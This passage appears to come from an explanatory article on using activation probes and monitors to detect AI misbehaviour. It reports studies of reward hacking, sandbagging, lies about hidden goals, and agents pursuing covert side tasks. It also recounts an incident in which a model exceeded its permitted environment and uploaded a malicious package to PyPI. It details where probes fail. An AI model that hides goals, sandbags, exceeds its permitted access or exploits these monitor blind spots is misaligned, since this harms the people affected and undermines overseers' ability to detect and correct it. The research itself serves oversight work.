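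Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause runs in progress and to find broken or impossible training tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can fix them. For both uses, the probes must flag hacking reliably, but the direction they read doesn't have to cause it. If developers wanted to prevent hacking by removing the direction, they would first have to show that removal makes hacking rarer without damaging the model's other abilities.

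How useful a flag is also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs contain a hack, about 95% of the flags are correct. If only one run in 1,000 contains a hack, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. A probe that works well on benchmarks where hacking is common may therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

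### Signals that come from explicit text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests how well probes detect sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias when the text no longer reveals the behaviour. In such experiments, the system prompt may tell the model to sandbag, or the model may mention its intention in its reasoning. Filtering out this kind of text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

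The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, they reached 0.51, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

Much of the detected signal therefore probably comes from the text that names the behaviour rather than the process that produces it. If a prompt tells a model to fail a test, later activations can carry that instruction whether or not the model obeys. The instruction then causes both the high probe score and the bad performance, just as x determines both h2 and the answer. When training causes the bad performance instead, there is no instruction to detect. A language model reading the transcript could also find an instruction in the prompt, and researchers who evaluate text monitors normally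 filter such evidence out.

The results for the specially trained models have other possible explanations. Training changes a model's activations, so the old probe direction may no longer fit them. A model may also have learned to give bad answers without representing them as deliberate failures. The filtering results don't depend on this change of model, so they are better evidence that the probes relied on the text.

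### When the same words can be true or false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in a larger study, *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their 163,016 training transcripts contain enough evidence to establish whether the last reply is false. In many, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an honest or dishonest answer. The reply can also be honest or dishonest, so neither "Yes" nor "No" reveals the label.

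The experimenters tested linear probes and three kinds of more flexible probe, two of which combine information from many layers and tokens. One test used agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After every tool call, the experimenters inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The activations behind these scores come after the agent's action, so they cannot have caused it, but they can still be an excellent sign that it happened.

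The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for that false-alarm rate on the test episodes themselves, so the rate on new episodes could differ.

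The agent's activations can also carry the instruction to pursue the side task, which the text monitors were not given, and this could account for part of the probes' lead. It cannot explain the whole result, because the agent already had the instruction in the steps before it began the side task, and those steps counted as negative examples.

Other tests remove the textual clue more completely. In one, two specially trained models both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the models' reasoning, which made the transcripts structurally identical. A probe still distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

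The two denials come from different models, so the probe could in principle be responding to which model wrote each one. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports this problem in a detector that used numerical representations of text rather than a model's activations. The detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the data mixed different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

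Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's denials of a goal it has with its denials of goals it doesn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. In this test the model stays the same but the text names different goals. Together, the two comparisons make it hard to explain the results by wording alone or by the model's identity alone.

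The probes added little to what the model's own output revealed in this test. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ranked the denials by how likely the model was to admit the falsehood in a follow-up answer instead of denying it. This ranking had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The information therefore reaches the model's output at the follow-up question, but this doesn't establish that the model used it when it wrote the original denial.

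Probes still failed when conditions changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to behave normally with free users. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 when the model denied this goal to business customers, but only 0.75 when it made the same denial to free users, and it caught just 2% of those denials. They suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal, which fits Ghosh's finding that truth probes follow a persona. Missing these denials may be harmless in a monitor that watches for promotion as it happens, but it matters more to an auditor who questions the model as a free user to learn what it will do with business customers.

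The model with an AUROC of 0.63 had been trained to do badly at mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the bad performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example. But the example also puts textual evidence back into the context, so the improvement could have the same cause as the high scores in the explicit-text study.

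### Monitoring and finding causes

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the current aims of Anthropic's interpretability team include monitoring misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. The search for root causes begins after an incident, when investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation drove its decision.

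To show that a monitor can tell whether a behaviour or state is present, researchers need to measure its detection rate and false-alarm rate on data that resemble deployment, including cases without the usual clues in the text. Fadnavis and colleagues' date probe could pass such a test for detecting dates, even though removing its directions barely changed the model's answers. Compute also matters, because a monitor may have to check every response. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a probe that needs little compute for most cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When one 8-billion-parameter model checked only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination worked as well as having that model check everything.

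Investigators have to show that changing a suspected factor changes the decision before they can call it a cause. Anthropic did this in its assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

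To test whether doubts about the simulation affected the model's actions, Anthropic edited the transcript at chosen points and reran the model from there. When it added signs of the real internet just before the model committed to the upload, statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% of runs to 88%. The share of runs in which the model acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. A monitor could have correctly detected these doubts, even though they did not determine the action.

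Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. In another test, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that momentum made the model more likely to continue.

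Anthropic also read the activations with natural language autoencoders and with the T-lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. When both tools indicated similar concepts, Anthropic took this as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded those concepts. The readings weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Such readings can suggest a hypothesis, as they did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6, but they cannot show that the encoded concept caused the upload. Investigators could test that by replacing the signal's value before the model decides and measuring whether uploads become more or less common.

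Editing a transcript may introduce unrealistic text, and it leaves the model's earlier harmful steps in the context. It also changes what the model reads, so it can show that a part of the situation influences the model without showing which internal signal carries that influence.

Neither method shows how the model acquired its tendency toward biased reasoning. Anthropic searched its training data and training runs for the origin and found no single root cause. Adding more alignment training tasks reduced such reasoning in a separate evaluation, but that doesn't show where it came from.
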